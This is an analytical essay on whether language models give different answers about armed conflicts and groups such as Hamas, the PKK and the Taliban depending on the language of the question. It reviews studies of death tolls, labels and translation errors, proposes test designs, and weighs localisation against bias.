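Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that the language of this reasoning can matter more than the language of the question. Nine models advised an invented country in the last round of a board game. The country could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons without facing retaliation. In one version it was already winning comfortably, so the strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended it in 40% of the English runs but in none of the Japanese runs.

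Touchent then added an instruction to reason in English or in Japanese, and combined each with both languages of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each combination 30 times, with these rates of recommended strikes:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

When the question was in English, switching the reasoning from English to Japanese cut the rate from 93% to 37%. When only the question was in Japanese, the rate was 80%, a difference from 93% small enough to be chance. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths, which the question did not mention.

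This resembles the finding that ChatGPT-4's translations leaned left when it translated Hebrew into English and right when it translated English into Hebrew. In both experiments, the language the model wrote in made a difference even when the text it was given was in another language. If that holds for armed movements, an Israeli who asks about Hamas in Hebrew but requests an answer in Arabic would get something closer to the usual Arabic answer.

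But the result may not carry over, because the crossed test covers only one model in one version of the game. In the main experiment, five of the nine models recommended the strike in nearly every condition, whatever the language. The added instruction, a single sentence, raised the rate for English from 40% to 93% on its own, almost as large a change as switching to Japanese reasoning produced. The model may therefore be responding to many things besides language.

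Japanese may also be a special case. Touchent connects the restraint with Japan's memory of the atomic bombings, which gave the language specific words for survivors and for the pianos and trees that survived. Japanese has no such history with Hamas or the PKK, and Arabic or Kurdish text about them carries different associations. The bombings also can't fully explain the restraint, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended no strikes in French either when its side was already winning.

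Deciding whether to launch is also different from reporting a death toll. Moral associations might well affect whether a model calls a strike justified, but they give it no new information about how many people the strike killed. Models may also do part of their reasoning out of sight, possibly in English, before replying in Arabic, and the experiment controlled only the language of the reasoning that Touchent could read.

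### Later training, mostly in English

Another common suspicion is that developers teach models caution and balance mainly in English, and that these habits weaken in other languages. There is little direct evidence for this, and the best comes from Waight and colleagues. After training Llama 2 on extra Chinese documents, they gave every version the standard later training in English. The answers in Chinese still favoured the government, so the English training did not remove what the model had picked up from Chinese text. The researchers did not try later training in Chinese, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better.

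The version of Gemma adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least in Russian, which hints at the same explanation. The weaker rejections of antisemitism that ADL found in Persian would also fit it.

In the nuclear game, Claude recommended fewer strikes in Japanese and French than in English when its side was already winning. If caution faded outside English, it should have recommended more. English-heavy later training may explain some weak answers in other languages, but models aren't always most careful in English.

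### Which cause fits which part of an answer

Scarce coverage of these strikes is the explanation that best fits the evasive answers. Such answers were common in Turkish and absent in Kurdish, even though Turkish has far more text overall, because they depend on how much text concerns the strikes themselves. The death tolls fit better with the model confusing different events, since a model that only copied its sources would have given figures close to those in the Arabic press.

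Labels and framing need a different explanation, because a model that has the facts right must still choose which words to use. The most likely cause is the usual wording in the language it is writing in, whether that wording comes from a ministry or from ordinary speakers. The stock phrases of Turkish officials are the clearest candidate for this kind of influence.

Verdicts probably depend on both the same texts and later training, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. In disputes such as the one over the Aegean islands, the texts in each language presumably favor a different country, which would explain why models' answers often favored the country whose language was used. The consistent answers across languages that Palestinians are oppressed are harder to explain from training text alone, unless Hebrew writing on the subject is more divided than outsiders assume or the models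 draw on English text for it.

For a chatbot that searches the web, the documents it finds probably matter most for recent events, such as the PKK's dissolution.

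## Could translation errors or chance explain the differences?

Translation errors and chance could explain some of the differences, especially the small ones. When a model's Hebrew and Arabic answers differ, the difference may be due to chance, or may be no larger than rewording the question within one language would produce. Translation may have changed the meaning of the question, or of the answer when it was translated back into English. The person or program that classified the answers may also have made a mistake.

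Faults in translation and scoring can create a gap between languages on their own. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on a test in 11 languages, which were initially 97.6 in English and 82.4 in French. Correcting only the test questions raised the French score to 90.4, and correcting only the rule that picks out the final answer raised it to 91.2. Both corrections together raised it to 98.8, against 99.6 in English, so the gap shrank from 15 points to less than one with no change to the model. These faults were easier to find because the test had right answers, unlike a question about who is justified over the Aegean islands.

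### How much would rewording have changed?

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) measures consistency across paraphrases and consistency across languages separately. The first is needed to interpret the second. Suppose a model calls Hamas terrorist in 90% of its Hebrew answers and 50% of its Arabic ones, over several wordings in each language. One Hebrew and one Arabic answer picked at random disagree half the time. But two Hebrew answers disagree 18% of the time and two Arabic answers 50% of the time, an average of 34%. This average is the paraphrase baseline, and only the other 16 points come from the change of language. In general:

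$$d_{HA}-\frac{d_{HH}+d_{AA}}{2}=(p_H-p_A)^2$$

Here $d$ is the chance that two answers disagree, with the letters showing the language of each, and $p$ is the share of a language's answers that use the label.

Rewording a question can often change a model's answer. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested language models on moral dilemmas. In about a quarter of the samples, fewer than four of five rewordings produced the same answer.

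The most careful attempt to separate the effect of language from that of wording concerns general politics. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They then repeated the test with new Spanish and French machine translations from DeepL. For a third round, they reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back.

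Of 30 shifts between languages, 13 were robust, meaning that they didn't depend on a few of the statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust with the new translations, and 11 did with the reworded statements, which also produced five new robust shifts. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shifts with the official wording and three with the rewording. GPT-3.5 moved about two points to the economic right in Spanish with the official wording and not at all with the rewording. Rewording the English statements alone moved four models' economic scores by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the shifts between languages, although the researchers collected those answers in a separate session.

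Every Spanish statement was also checked for changes in meaning before any answers were examined. Leaving out the ten flagged statements reversed none of the robust shifts between Spanish and English. The language effect therefore seems real, but estimates of its size and direction for a particular model are unreliable if they rest on one wording.

### A rough baseline for verdicts on conflicts

No study of armed movements has a baseline of this kind, but *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reports enough figures to calculate a rough one for political disputes. Its published totals include two models that could not answer in translation, one of which, Mistral, changed its verdicts more than any other model. The table therefore leaves out both and compares each verdict from the other seven models with the one for the plain English question.

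| Change to the prompt | Verdicts changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into the local language or languages | 30 of 126 | 24% |
| Argument for the opposite side added | 27 of 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides added | 25 of 168 | 15% |
| Question reversed | 15 of 168 | 9% |

This comparison gave translation more chances to change a verdict. In disputes with two local languages, the researchers counted a change if the verdict moved in either one. The 525 translated answers imply seven such disputes and eleven questions with a single local language. Across seven models, that makes 175 chances rather than 126, so the rate of change per chance could be as low as 17%.

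The sets of questions also differ, because the researchers translated only 18 of the 24. This makes translation's effect look smaller by comparison, since the six questions they left out, on subjects such as religion in politics and foreign intervention, were among the easiest to shift. The study's counts for each question show that the other three methods changed 24% of verdicts on those six, but only 37 of 378, or 10%, on the 18 translated questions. Even the low estimate for translation is well above that 10%.

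None of those methods is a plain rewording, so we have to estimate the effect of rewording from the three English wordings of each question, which produced conflicting verdicts in 17 of the 126 cases. If every question had a small chance of producing such a conflict, a fresh set of three answers would seldom produce a new majority, and chance and wording together would explain only two or three of the 30 changes. If the conflicts were concentrated in a few disputes on which the models had no consistent verdict, such as Kashmir, chance and wording could explain about 15. With only one answer per wording, the data can't narrow this range much.

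Chance alone wouldn't make models favour Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. The researchers report a tendency of this kind but don't say how many of the 18 reversals between languages followed it. If at least 14 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since 18 coin tosses give 14 or more heads only about 1.5% of the time. This calculation assumes the reversals are independent, which they may not be, because all seven models received the same translations and one badly translated question could push several of them the same way.

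### When the translated question is a different question

The Qatar University researchers translated their questions with Google Translate for Ukrainian and Microsoft's Azure for the other languages. One of the examples they print contains a serious translation error, though they call such errors unlikely. The English and Ukrainian versions of the question ask which side "is justified" in the war in Ukraine. The Russian version instead uses a verb that means something like "came forward" or "took part", and it misspells "Russia" in the list of permitted answers. No model changed its verdict on the war when the question was translated, so the error had no visible effect. But part of the evidence that the verdict holds in Russian comes from the Russian question, which didn't ask which side was justified.

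The translations differ more subtly in the Aegean example. The Turkish question is which side is right, while the Greek question is which side is vindicated, which can suggest that a court or later events have settled the matter. Both are defensible translations of "justified". The difference probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's answers favoured each country in its own language, but a second translation would have been an easy way to check.

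Translation is more likely to change a question's meaning when the question is about armed movements, because the key words belong to one side's vocabulary in some languages and not in others. "Hamas" is an acronym of the Arabic for "Islamic Resistance Movement", so in Arabic the question "Is Hamas a resistance movement?" nearly repeats the group's name, and a yes may reflect little more than the name. In Hebrew the name doesn't contain the word for resistance, so a yes is more clearly an opinion.

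Even a correct translation of "martyr" can change whom a question is about. In Turkish, *şehit* is the standard word for a soldier killed fighting the PKK, while the PKK uses the Kurmanji form, *şehîd*, for its own dead. Both come from the Arabic *shahid*, which Palestinians use for civilians killed in an airstrike as well as for fighters. Hebrew speakers use the borrowed Arabic word mostly for Palestinians who die carrying out attacks, and a different word for fallen Israeli soldiers. A question about the "martyrs" of a Turkish airstrike could therefore refer to Turkish soldiers when asked in Turkish and to PKK fighters when asked in Kurmanji.

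In Kurmanji, the PKK's usual word for its fighters is *gerîla*. Turkish has *gerilla*, but anyone who uses it for the PKK is visibly avoiding the official term, "terrorist". Turkish official statements use *terör örgütü* ("terror organisation") beside "PKK" so often that it is almost part of the name. If a model answers yes in Turkish to "Is the PKK a terrorist organisation?", that could partly come from this familiar pairing. In Kurmanji, the equivalent phrase probably appears most often in reports of what Turkey says. Nobody appears to have measured how far these differences in usage affect a model's answers.

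### Who reads the answers

Translation can also change the answers, as it did with some political terms when ChatGPT-4 translated Hebrew texts into English. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, the Llama 3 model that classified the answers received the translated ones only in English. A random check found 58 of 60 classifications correct, which is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to about 11%. About a sixth of all the answers came from translated questions, so a sample of 60 would contain about ten of them, too few to show much about how well Llama 3 classified them.

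The majority vote would remove most of the errors if they were random. At an error rate of 3%, three answers that all took the same side would get a verdict for the wrong side about once in 380 times. But the translator always renders a given Turkish hedge the same way, so a judge that misreads it once may well misread it in all three answers.

### How well the airstrike study holds up

Steinert and Kazenwadel avoided much of the risk of translation error by asking for a number. "Ten people were killed" is hard to mistranslate, and its meaning doesn't depend on tone. Hand coding and spot checks by native speakers reduced the risk further. They repeated the question 50 times per strike, so chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain the 34% gap, which was also about three times its standard error.

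But asking each question 50 times doesn't protect against bad wording, because the script used the same translation every time. All the questions followed one pattern, so a mistake in it could have affected the answers about every strike. The researchers published no comparison of the wordings they had tried, so we don't know whether, for example, asking in Hebrew how many people "died" would have produced different tolls from asking how many "were killed".

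Place names are another possible source of error. Sinjar is *Sincar* in Turkish and usually *Şengal* or *Şingal* in Kurmanji. If GPT-3.5 left the English spelling in a Kurdish question, the town appeared under a name that Kurdish texts seldom use. The native speakers may have caught mistakes like this, but they saw only a sample.

Using two conflicts guards well against the objection that one language simply has more text, but less well against translation errors. If each conflict had one unrelated translation error, as likely to raise the number in one language as in the other, both errors would push it in the predicted direction one time in four. Translation is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the evasive answers, the civilian deaths and the mentions of killed children all differ in the same direction in both conflicts, and a single mistranslated word would hardly affect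 all three.

### How much Kurdish do the models know?

The Turkish-Kurdish half of the study is more doubtful because models handle Kurmanji badly. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini had to translate English text into Kurmanji, but both produced all of it in Sorani, another variety of Kurdish. Sorani is normally written in an Arabic-based script rather than Kurmanji's Latin letters. Rerunning the airstrike script with GPT-5.4 as the translator might therefore put every Kurdish question into Sorani.

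Decades of suppression, including bans on the public use of Kurdish in Turkey between 1923 and 1991, are one reason written Kurdish is scarce, according to *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026). The paper also reports that Kurmanji is in two well-known translation tests but missing from GlobalPIQA and Global MMLU, which test reasoning and knowledge in many languages. Developers therefore can't use GlobalPIQA or Global MMLU to check how well a model answers questions in Kurmanji.

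Results for Sorani are better, but in one study they varied widely between accounts. *A Multi-Account Statistical Evaluation of ChatGPT Proficiency in the Kurdish Sorani Language* (Hassan, Abdulla and colleagues, 2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT ten times from each of four accounts. ChatGPT answered 69.75% correctly in Sorani and 73.6% in Arabic. The four accounts' Sorani scores ranged from 60.6% to 75.2%, a much larger gap than the one between the languages. The cause is unclear, but anyone who tested Kurdish on one account and Arabic on another could easily have mistaken a difference between accounts for a difference between languages.

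Weak Kurdish could also have affected the airstrike results. GPT-3.5 gave no evasive answers in Kurmanji, possibly because Kurdish text covers the strikes better than Turkish text does. But a model with a poor grasp of the language might also give a plausible number whenever it recognises the words for "airstrike" and "killed", in which case the Kurdish figures would be mostly guesses. This objection applies less to the Hebrew-Arabic gap, since models are much better at both languages.

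Missing answers can also distort a comparison when a model is weak in one of the languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendum questions in the country's four national languages. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, which has very few speakers. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no votes lowers the 82% to about 48%. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, so a strong model can be consistent even in a language with few speakers.

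### A test that would be hard to explain away

A convincing test needs attacks by both sides, several wordings in each language and a reference language. This is about the smallest version that would do for death tolls:

| Conflict | Languages | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and Hamas | Hebrew, Arabic, English | 50 by Israel, 50 by Hamas |
| Turkey and the PKK | Turkish, Kurmanji, English | 50 by Turkey, 50 by the PKK |
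| Afghanistan | Pashto, Dari, English | 50 by US-led forces, 50 by the Taliban |

Native speakers of each language should write four wordings of the question from a description of what it has to ask, so that no version is a translation of another. Other speakers should then check the wordings for differences in meaning before anyone sees an answer. Repeating each wording five times gives 20 answers per attack and language, or 18,000 per model. The airstrike study used 50 per strike and language, but the gap varied so much from strike to strike that extra repetitions of one question add little.

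Fifty attacks by each side should be enough to distinguish the two main explanations. If models give lower tolls in the attacker's language, the tolls should be about 34% higher in Arabic for Israeli attacks and about 34% lower in Arabic for Hamas attacks, a difference of 68 points. If models simply give higher tolls in Arabic, the difference should be near zero. The standard error of the difference would be about 16 points, assuming the same scatter as in the airstrike study.

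Researchers should use the same script to ask about earthquakes and other disasters with well-recorded death tolls. If a model also gives higher death tolls in Kurmanji than in Turkish for these, the gap is not specific to the conflict.

A shorter test could check whether the labels change with the language. Asking four wordings of "Is the PKK a terrorist organisation?" 50 times each in Turkish, Kurmanji and English would produce 600 answers per model. The matching question about "resistance" would add another 600. Researchers should also ask whether the United States lists the group, because a model that gets this wrong in Kurmanji may be too inaccurate in that language for its other answers to be informative. Two speakers of each language should classify the untranslated answers and count refusals separately. The script should alternate the languages within each session so that differences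 between accounts or days don't affect the comparison.

Afghanistan will give the least clear result, because the Taliban and many of the people they killed speak Pashto. In many American airstrikes, Pashto is the language of the targeted group, but in a Taliban bombing in Kandahar, both the attackers and the victims may speak it. Bombings in mainly Dari-speaking areas would allow a clearer comparison, and the researchers should choose those attacks before they collect any answers.

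## Is the shift a bias or a reasonable adaptation to the audience?

A difference between a model's Hebrew and Arabic answers can survive rewording and fresh translation and still be harmless. A guidebook to Istanbul written for Turks differs from one written for foreigners, and nobody calls that bias. People who do call a language effect a bias usually mean one of three things:

- The answer is far from the best-supported facts.
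- The answers systematically favour the side to which the asker presumably belongs.
- Speakers of some languages get worse service, such as larger errors, older information or no answer at all.

A model can fail any one of these standards and pass the other two. Suppose good records show that an Israeli strike killed 10 people, and four invented models give these death tolls:

| Hebrew answers | Arabic answers | Far from the facts? | Favour the asker's side? | Worse service for some? |
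|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | 12 | Slightly | Yes | No |
| 10 | 5 half the time, 15 the other half | Only in Arabic | No | Yes, for Arabic speakers |
| 14 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Arabic speakers |

The airstrike study's measure would not detect the problem in the third row, because the average is 10 in both languages and the gap is zero. The fourth row most closely resembles GPT-3.5's answers about Israeli strikes, which gave figures that were too high in both languages and higher in Arabic. The row's gap between 14 and 20 is 35% by the study's formula.

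"Favour" in that row can only mean favour compared with what other users read, since 14 still exaggerates the harm Israel did.

### Which differences can a missing phrase explain?

Some answers that seem to contradict each other are both true once we add whose law or usage they refer to. American law designates Hamas a terrorist organisation, and the Turkish government describes it as a liberation group. If a model gave the first description in English and the second in Turkish without attributing either, adding the attributions would remove the contradiction.

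A strike has one death toll, so adapting to the audience cannot justify giving Hebrew and Arabic speakers different figures, such as 14 and 20. The two figures could count different things, for example only civilians and everyone killed, but then the answer should include that detail in both languages.

The Arabic figures for the Israeli strikes were further from the conflict database than the Hebrew ones, so raising the Hebrew figures to match the Arabic would have made them less accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel published no similar check of the Kurdish figures, so it remains unclear which language gave more accurate figures for the Turkish strikes.

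Evasive answers fail all three standards. If a Turkish speaker is told that a recorded Turkish strike never happened, the answer is false, favours Turkey, and leaves the user less informed than a Kurdish speaker who asked the same question. The error that favours the user's presumed side also serves the user poorly. Even an honest reply that the number is unknown serves Hebrew speakers worse if they get it more often than Arabic speakers who ask about the same strikes.

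Which language gets worse answers can depend on the subject. *Same violence, different answer* tested questions about controlling partners and found that Hebrew answers were among the most protective and Arabic answers among the least. The same Hebrew speaker might get good advice about an abusive husband and be told that an airstrike did not happen.

Shifts in labels are harder to judge. Asked whether the PKK is a terrorist organisation, chatbots typically answered "yes" in Turkish and "controversial" in English, Spanish and Greek. "Yes" leaves out that people dispute the label, while "controversial" leaves out the legal listing, which users asking in those languages might need to know about. Adding "Turkey lists it" wouldn't help a user who wants to know what the PKK really is, because that is a different question from who lists it.

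Framing can mislead even when every sentence is true, but some of it can be checked against the facts. Steinert and Kazenwadel coded mentions of dead civilians and children because these suggest indiscriminate violence. GPT-3.5 mentioned killed children far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. Depending on whether children died in a given strike, either many Hebrew answers left out something important or some Arabic answers invented it. The published word analysis doesn't show which happened because it doesn't compare the mentions with the records of each strike.

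### The case for adapting the answer

The best argument for adaptation is that people need to know the law they live under. Turkish courts have treated praise of the PKK as terrorist propaganda. A student in Ankara who asks whether she can share a PKK poster needs to know this far more than she needs a survey of world opinion. A student in Buenos Aires hardly needs to know it, so the same answer would not serve both students well.

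OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. According to the company, governments want systems that are adapted to local laws and cultural norms, not just translated. In one pilot, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT for Estonian students to follow the local curriculum. Few people would object to that. OpenAI also says that localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

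Speakers of different languages also start with different background knowledge. Most Kurdish readers already know who Abdullah Öcalan is, and most Israelis know what happened on 7 October. A good short answer focuses on what the reader doesn't know, so two good answers to the same question could differ considerably.

The background argument is a sound defence of some differences in framing, but the GPT-3.5 answers that Steinert and Kazenwadel studied shifted in the opposite direction to the one it would justify. If the model had been filling gaps in its readers' knowledge, the Hebrew answers should have said more about dead Palestinian civilians, whom the Israeli press presumably covers less, and the Arabic answers more about Hamas. Instead, each audience got more of what it had probably already heard.

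English-language editors also disagree about what to call Hamas, as the American dispute over "militant" and "terrorist" shows, so English is not a neutral standard, although researchers often measure answers in other languages against it. The BBC avoids calling Hamas a terrorist group except in quotations or with attribution, according to Arab News' *BBC criticizes news presenter for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’* (2025), and it criticized a presenter who broke this rule.

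English-language news also varies in how it attributes death tolls. *Media Coverage of War Victims* counted phrases that cast doubt on the figures in Al Jazeera English, the BBC and CNN. Of Al Jazeera English's 10,601 mentions of victims, four included "Hamas officials", and all four were about Palestinians. Hamas officials are a far more likely source for deaths in Gaza than for deaths in Israel, so this is weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks. A fair comparison would also count how often reports cite the Israeli army as the source for Israeli deaths. Still, a developer who made a model's answers in all languages follow English usage would have to decide which English usage to copy.

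Sometimes a word's meaning differs between languages. The law professor Zinaida Miller, quoted by Northeastern University, says "intifada" refers both to two Palestinian uprisings and, more generally, to the idea of rising up. In Arabic it is an ordinary noun that people also use for revolts elsewhere, such as the Iraqi one of 1991. An Arabic answer can therefore use the word without alluding to Hamas, which is hardly possible in English.

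### Can two languages disagree without either being wrong?

A more philosophical defence of the shift is that speakers of two languages may use slightly different concepts, so that the correct answer to the same question is "yes" in one language and "no" in the other. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this argument with a non-political example. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 68% of Japanese speakers thought that someone who had studied skiing through textbooks and videos, but had never skied, knew how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. The pattern reversed for someone who had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. In that case, 79% of English speakers thought the person knew how to sing, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

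If the Japanese phrase simply means something different, neither group is mistaken, which philosophers call a faultless disagreement. A developer must then choose between a model whose answers agree across languages and one whose answers follow what speakers of each language would say. Mizumoto and colleagues found both kinds among the chatbots they tested. Microsoft's Copilot mostly followed ordinary usage in each language, while ChatGPT mostly gave the same answer in both, although both products ran on GPT-4o. These patterns are rough, with only five to ten answers per case, but they suggest that consistency depends partly on how a company trains its product.

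The argument might apply to some uses of "terrorist". The usual Hebrew word, *mehabel*, comes from a root connected with damage and sabotage, and Israeli news reports use it for Palestinians who attack soldiers as well as those who attack civilians. Many English definitions of terrorism require civilian victims. A model asked whether gunmen who attacked an army post were terrorists could therefore be correct in answering yes in Hebrew and no in English.

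But the ski example works only because nobody knows of a cultural difference between Americans and Japanese that would explain both results. Mizumoto and colleagues rely on this when they conclude that the difference must be linguistic. The shift on Hamas has an obvious political explanation, since many Hebrew speakers have been its targets. Arabic speakers also disagree about whether Hamas is a terrorist organisation, even though they use the same Arabic word for "terrorist". A difference in concepts may account for a few puzzling answers, but it can't justify the shift in general.

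### The BBC in English and Arabic

News organisations that publish in several languages face the same problem. The BBC's editorial standards committee commissioned a comparison of how its English website and BBC Arabic covered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between May and October 2024. Jewish News' *BBC’s 10 most shocking anti-Israel scandals exposed in damning dossier* reports the results from a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the committee. The English site published 535 articles, including 19 about the hostages Hamas took on 7 October, while BBC Arabic published 523 articles and none about the hostages.

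Differences between Arabic and English audiences would be a good reason for an Arabic site to run three hostage stories instead of 19, but not to run none, because the hostages were central to the ceasefire talks, which mattered a great deal to Arabic readers. Some of BBC Arabic's reports on the talks presumably mentioned the hostages, though, so the count doesn't show that its readers never heard about them.

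The memo also criticises BBC Arabic's coverage of an attack that killed children on the Israeli side. According to The Jerusalem Post, BBC Arabic didn't mention the children's deaths and the next day published claims that Israel had faked the attack. If this is accurate, the coverage failed factually as well as being slanted in what it included, and it resembles GPT-3.5's evasive answers.

The evidence comes from a critic, Prescott, who told MPs that his memo deliberately highlighted faults and left out anything to celebrate (transcript of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC*, 2025). An MP pointed out that another internal review he had used called the coverage of the American election "generally excellent". An earlier in-house review of BBC Arabic had found no editorial "red flags", so even people inside one organisation disagreed about how much difference between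 languages was acceptable.

Critics have also found fault with the English version. *Transediting necropolitics BBC's Arabic and English coverage of Gaza's digital blackout* compares an Arabic and an English BBC report on the loss of phone and internet service in Gaza in October 2023, and criticises the English one for presenting the blackout as a humanitarian problem with a technical cause. The comparison covers only two articles, but it is a reason not to assume that when the two versions differ, the Arabic one must be inaccurate.

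Omissions are harder to justify in a chatbot's answers than in a newsroom's coverage. Editors at BBC Arabic have to guess what their readers want to know about, and they might reasonably decide that a small strike isn't news. Someone who asks a chatbot about a particular strike has already chosen the subject, so the same reasoning can't justify an answer that describes a different attack. Readers of BBC Arabic also know which outlet they are reading and can compare it with others, while chatbot users see one product with the same name in every language.

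### Wikipedia's editions

Wikipedia has one neutrality policy for all its languages, but a separate community of volunteers writes each edition. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared how 20 editions described 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and scored the verbs for power and agency, the capacity to act on purpose. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, the verb gives Jack more of both. They then compared the scores for each language community's own side with those for its enemies.

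The Hebrew edition portrayed its own side as more powerful and more active than the enemy, while the Arabic edition portrayed its own side as less powerful and less active. In Arabic articles, the typical words were "defend" and "protect" where their own side scored high, and "impossible" and "unable" where it scored low. Descriptions of wars in which a language community had no part were much the same across editions.

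The Arabic edition, like the Hebrew one, may favor its own side, because a side that looks weak can win sympathy. Readers may pity fighters who "could not hold the village" more than they admire fighters who "took the village." Xia and Gomez-Zara also cite an earlier study by Oeberst and colleagues that looked directly at blame in 35 conflicts. Each edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible than the opponent.

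Some of the difference accurately reflects who won. The side associated with Arabic won 31% of its battles in the data, and an article about a defeat will naturally contain more verbs of losing. Across the 20 editions, the share of battles won correlated at 0.95 with how much more power an edition gave its own side. But who won can't explain all of the difference, because the Hebrew and Arabic editions still differed from the English one in opposite directions after Xia and Gomez-Zara controlled for the winner of each battle and several measures of how people edited the articles.

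The study doesn't examine Wikipedia's articles on Hamas, the PKK or the Taliban, and neither Turkish nor Kurdish is among its 20 languages. It also leaves out wars in which the two sides share an official language, so it would exclude a war between the Taliban and an Afghan government.

Wikipedia is a better precedent for critics of adaptation than for its defenders. Its differing accounts arise without any central plan, but under its own policy they are departures from neutrality, not a service to readers. Language also isn't their only cause. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite research on the Croatian edition, where a small group of administrators had enough power to sustain nationalist rewriting of history. The Serbian edition, written in a very similar language but with power more widely shared, had no comparable distortion.

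### Language is a poor guide to where someone lives

The main objection to adapting answers by language is that most of the reasons for adapting them depend on something else, such as the law in the user's country. An Arabic speaker is most likely to be from Egypt, which has nearly 110 million of the roughly 380 million speakers, but a model that assumed this would be wrong about seven times in ten. Arab governments' policies also conflict. Qatar has hosted Hamas's political leaders since 2012, while the United Arab Emirates lists the Muslim Brotherhood, the movement from which Hamas grew, as a terrorist organisation.

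Guessing a user's country from the language of the question can do harm when the guess is wrong. About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, most of whom speak Arabic as their first language, and praising Hamas in public is a crime there. If an Arabic speaker in Haifa asks whether he may post a picture of a Hamas leader, and the model answers as if he lived in a country more tolerant of the movement, he could be arrested for following its answer.

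Kurdish is no better a guide to where a user lives. Kurmanji speakers live in Turkey, Syria, Iraq and Iran, and many have settled in Germany, which banned the PKK in 1993. Pashto is arguably the worst case, since more of its speakers live in Pakistan than in Afghanistan. In Pakistan, "the Taliban" may mean the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that fights the Pakistani state. A model that treated every Pashto question as coming from Afghanistan could describe the wrong organisation.

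Hebrew and Turkish indicate where a user lives much more reliably, because most of their speakers live in Israel and Turkey, but they are still unreliable signs of which side of the conflict the user supports. Many Kurds in Turkey went to school only in Turkish and write it more easily than Kurdish. If a model's Turkish answers favour the Turkish state on the assumption that the user is an ethnic Turk, those answers don't suit Kurdish users. All four languages also have diasporas whose members live under other laws and may have left because they disagreed with the government.

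Defenders of localisation can accept all this and still get most of what they want. The user's location can roughly determine which law applies, and when it is missing or wrong, the user can name the country or the model can ask. The student in Ankara then gets the warning about Turkish law whether she writes in Turkish, Kurdish or English, which is better for her than an answer that changes with the language she uses.

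Some evidence suggests that stating the context in the prompt is enough to adapt a model's answers to an audience. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tested how well models' answers suited Arabic cultural norms, with and without a one-sentence instruction to respond in line with Arabic values. The instruction raised GPT-5's average score from 3.62 to 4.15 and Gemini 3.1's from 3.92 to 4.57. Both models then outscored every specialised Arabic model in the test, even when those models had the same instruction. However, GPT-5's score on vice and prohibited conduct fell from 3.60 to 3.31.

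"Arabic values" would be a bad instruction for a question about Hamas, though, because it assumes a shared opinion that Arabic speakers don't have. In the same test, a general instruction to answer clearly and objectively lowered the scores of two specialised Arabic models, perhaps because it encouraged a balance that the raters considered false. Audiences may disagree about whether a balanced answer is evasive. Naming a country's law avoids this problem, but asking for a culture's view does not.

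Adapting answers to the user's location also carries a political risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was developing a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. One source said the country wanted the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A government that can influence the local version would be tempted to shape its answers about armed movements the government opposes. Using location to tell users what the law is seems fine, but using it to decide which account of Hamas they get would repeat the original problem, with answers varying by country instead of by language.

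### Do users come to believe different things?

Steinert and Kazenwadel worry mainly about how the answers affect readers. In the University of Zurich's press release, Steinert warns that chatbots could reinforce separate perceptions on each side of a language divide and, in the future, even fuel conflicts. Conflict researchers have long thought that wars happen partly because the two sides have different information. According to the article, a careful reader can often tell a good newspaper from a bad one but can't easily see where a chatbot's slant came from.

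No published experiment appears to have tested this fear by showing users a model's answers in different languages and measuring what they believe afterwards. Chupilkin (September 2026) also leaves the effect on beliefs about the war in Ukraine to future studies with human users.

Other experiments make it plausible that people change their minds after reading a chatbot's answers. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants' average attitude score rose from about 25 to 36 after a conversation with a model, a moderate effect of 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was about the same whatever nationality they believed the model had, although they reported less human-like trust in a model they believed was Chinese. So a reader who suspects a foreign slant may not be much harder to persuade.

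*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared people's beliefs before and after they read an AI answer. Participants agreed with the AI more often on factual claims than on matters of opinion, and their beliefs about factual claims also moved further towards the extremes. If this carries over to armed conflicts, a wrong death toll may influence readers more than a slanted verdict. That would be unfortunate, because differing death tolls are the one kind of difference that localisation can't justify at all.

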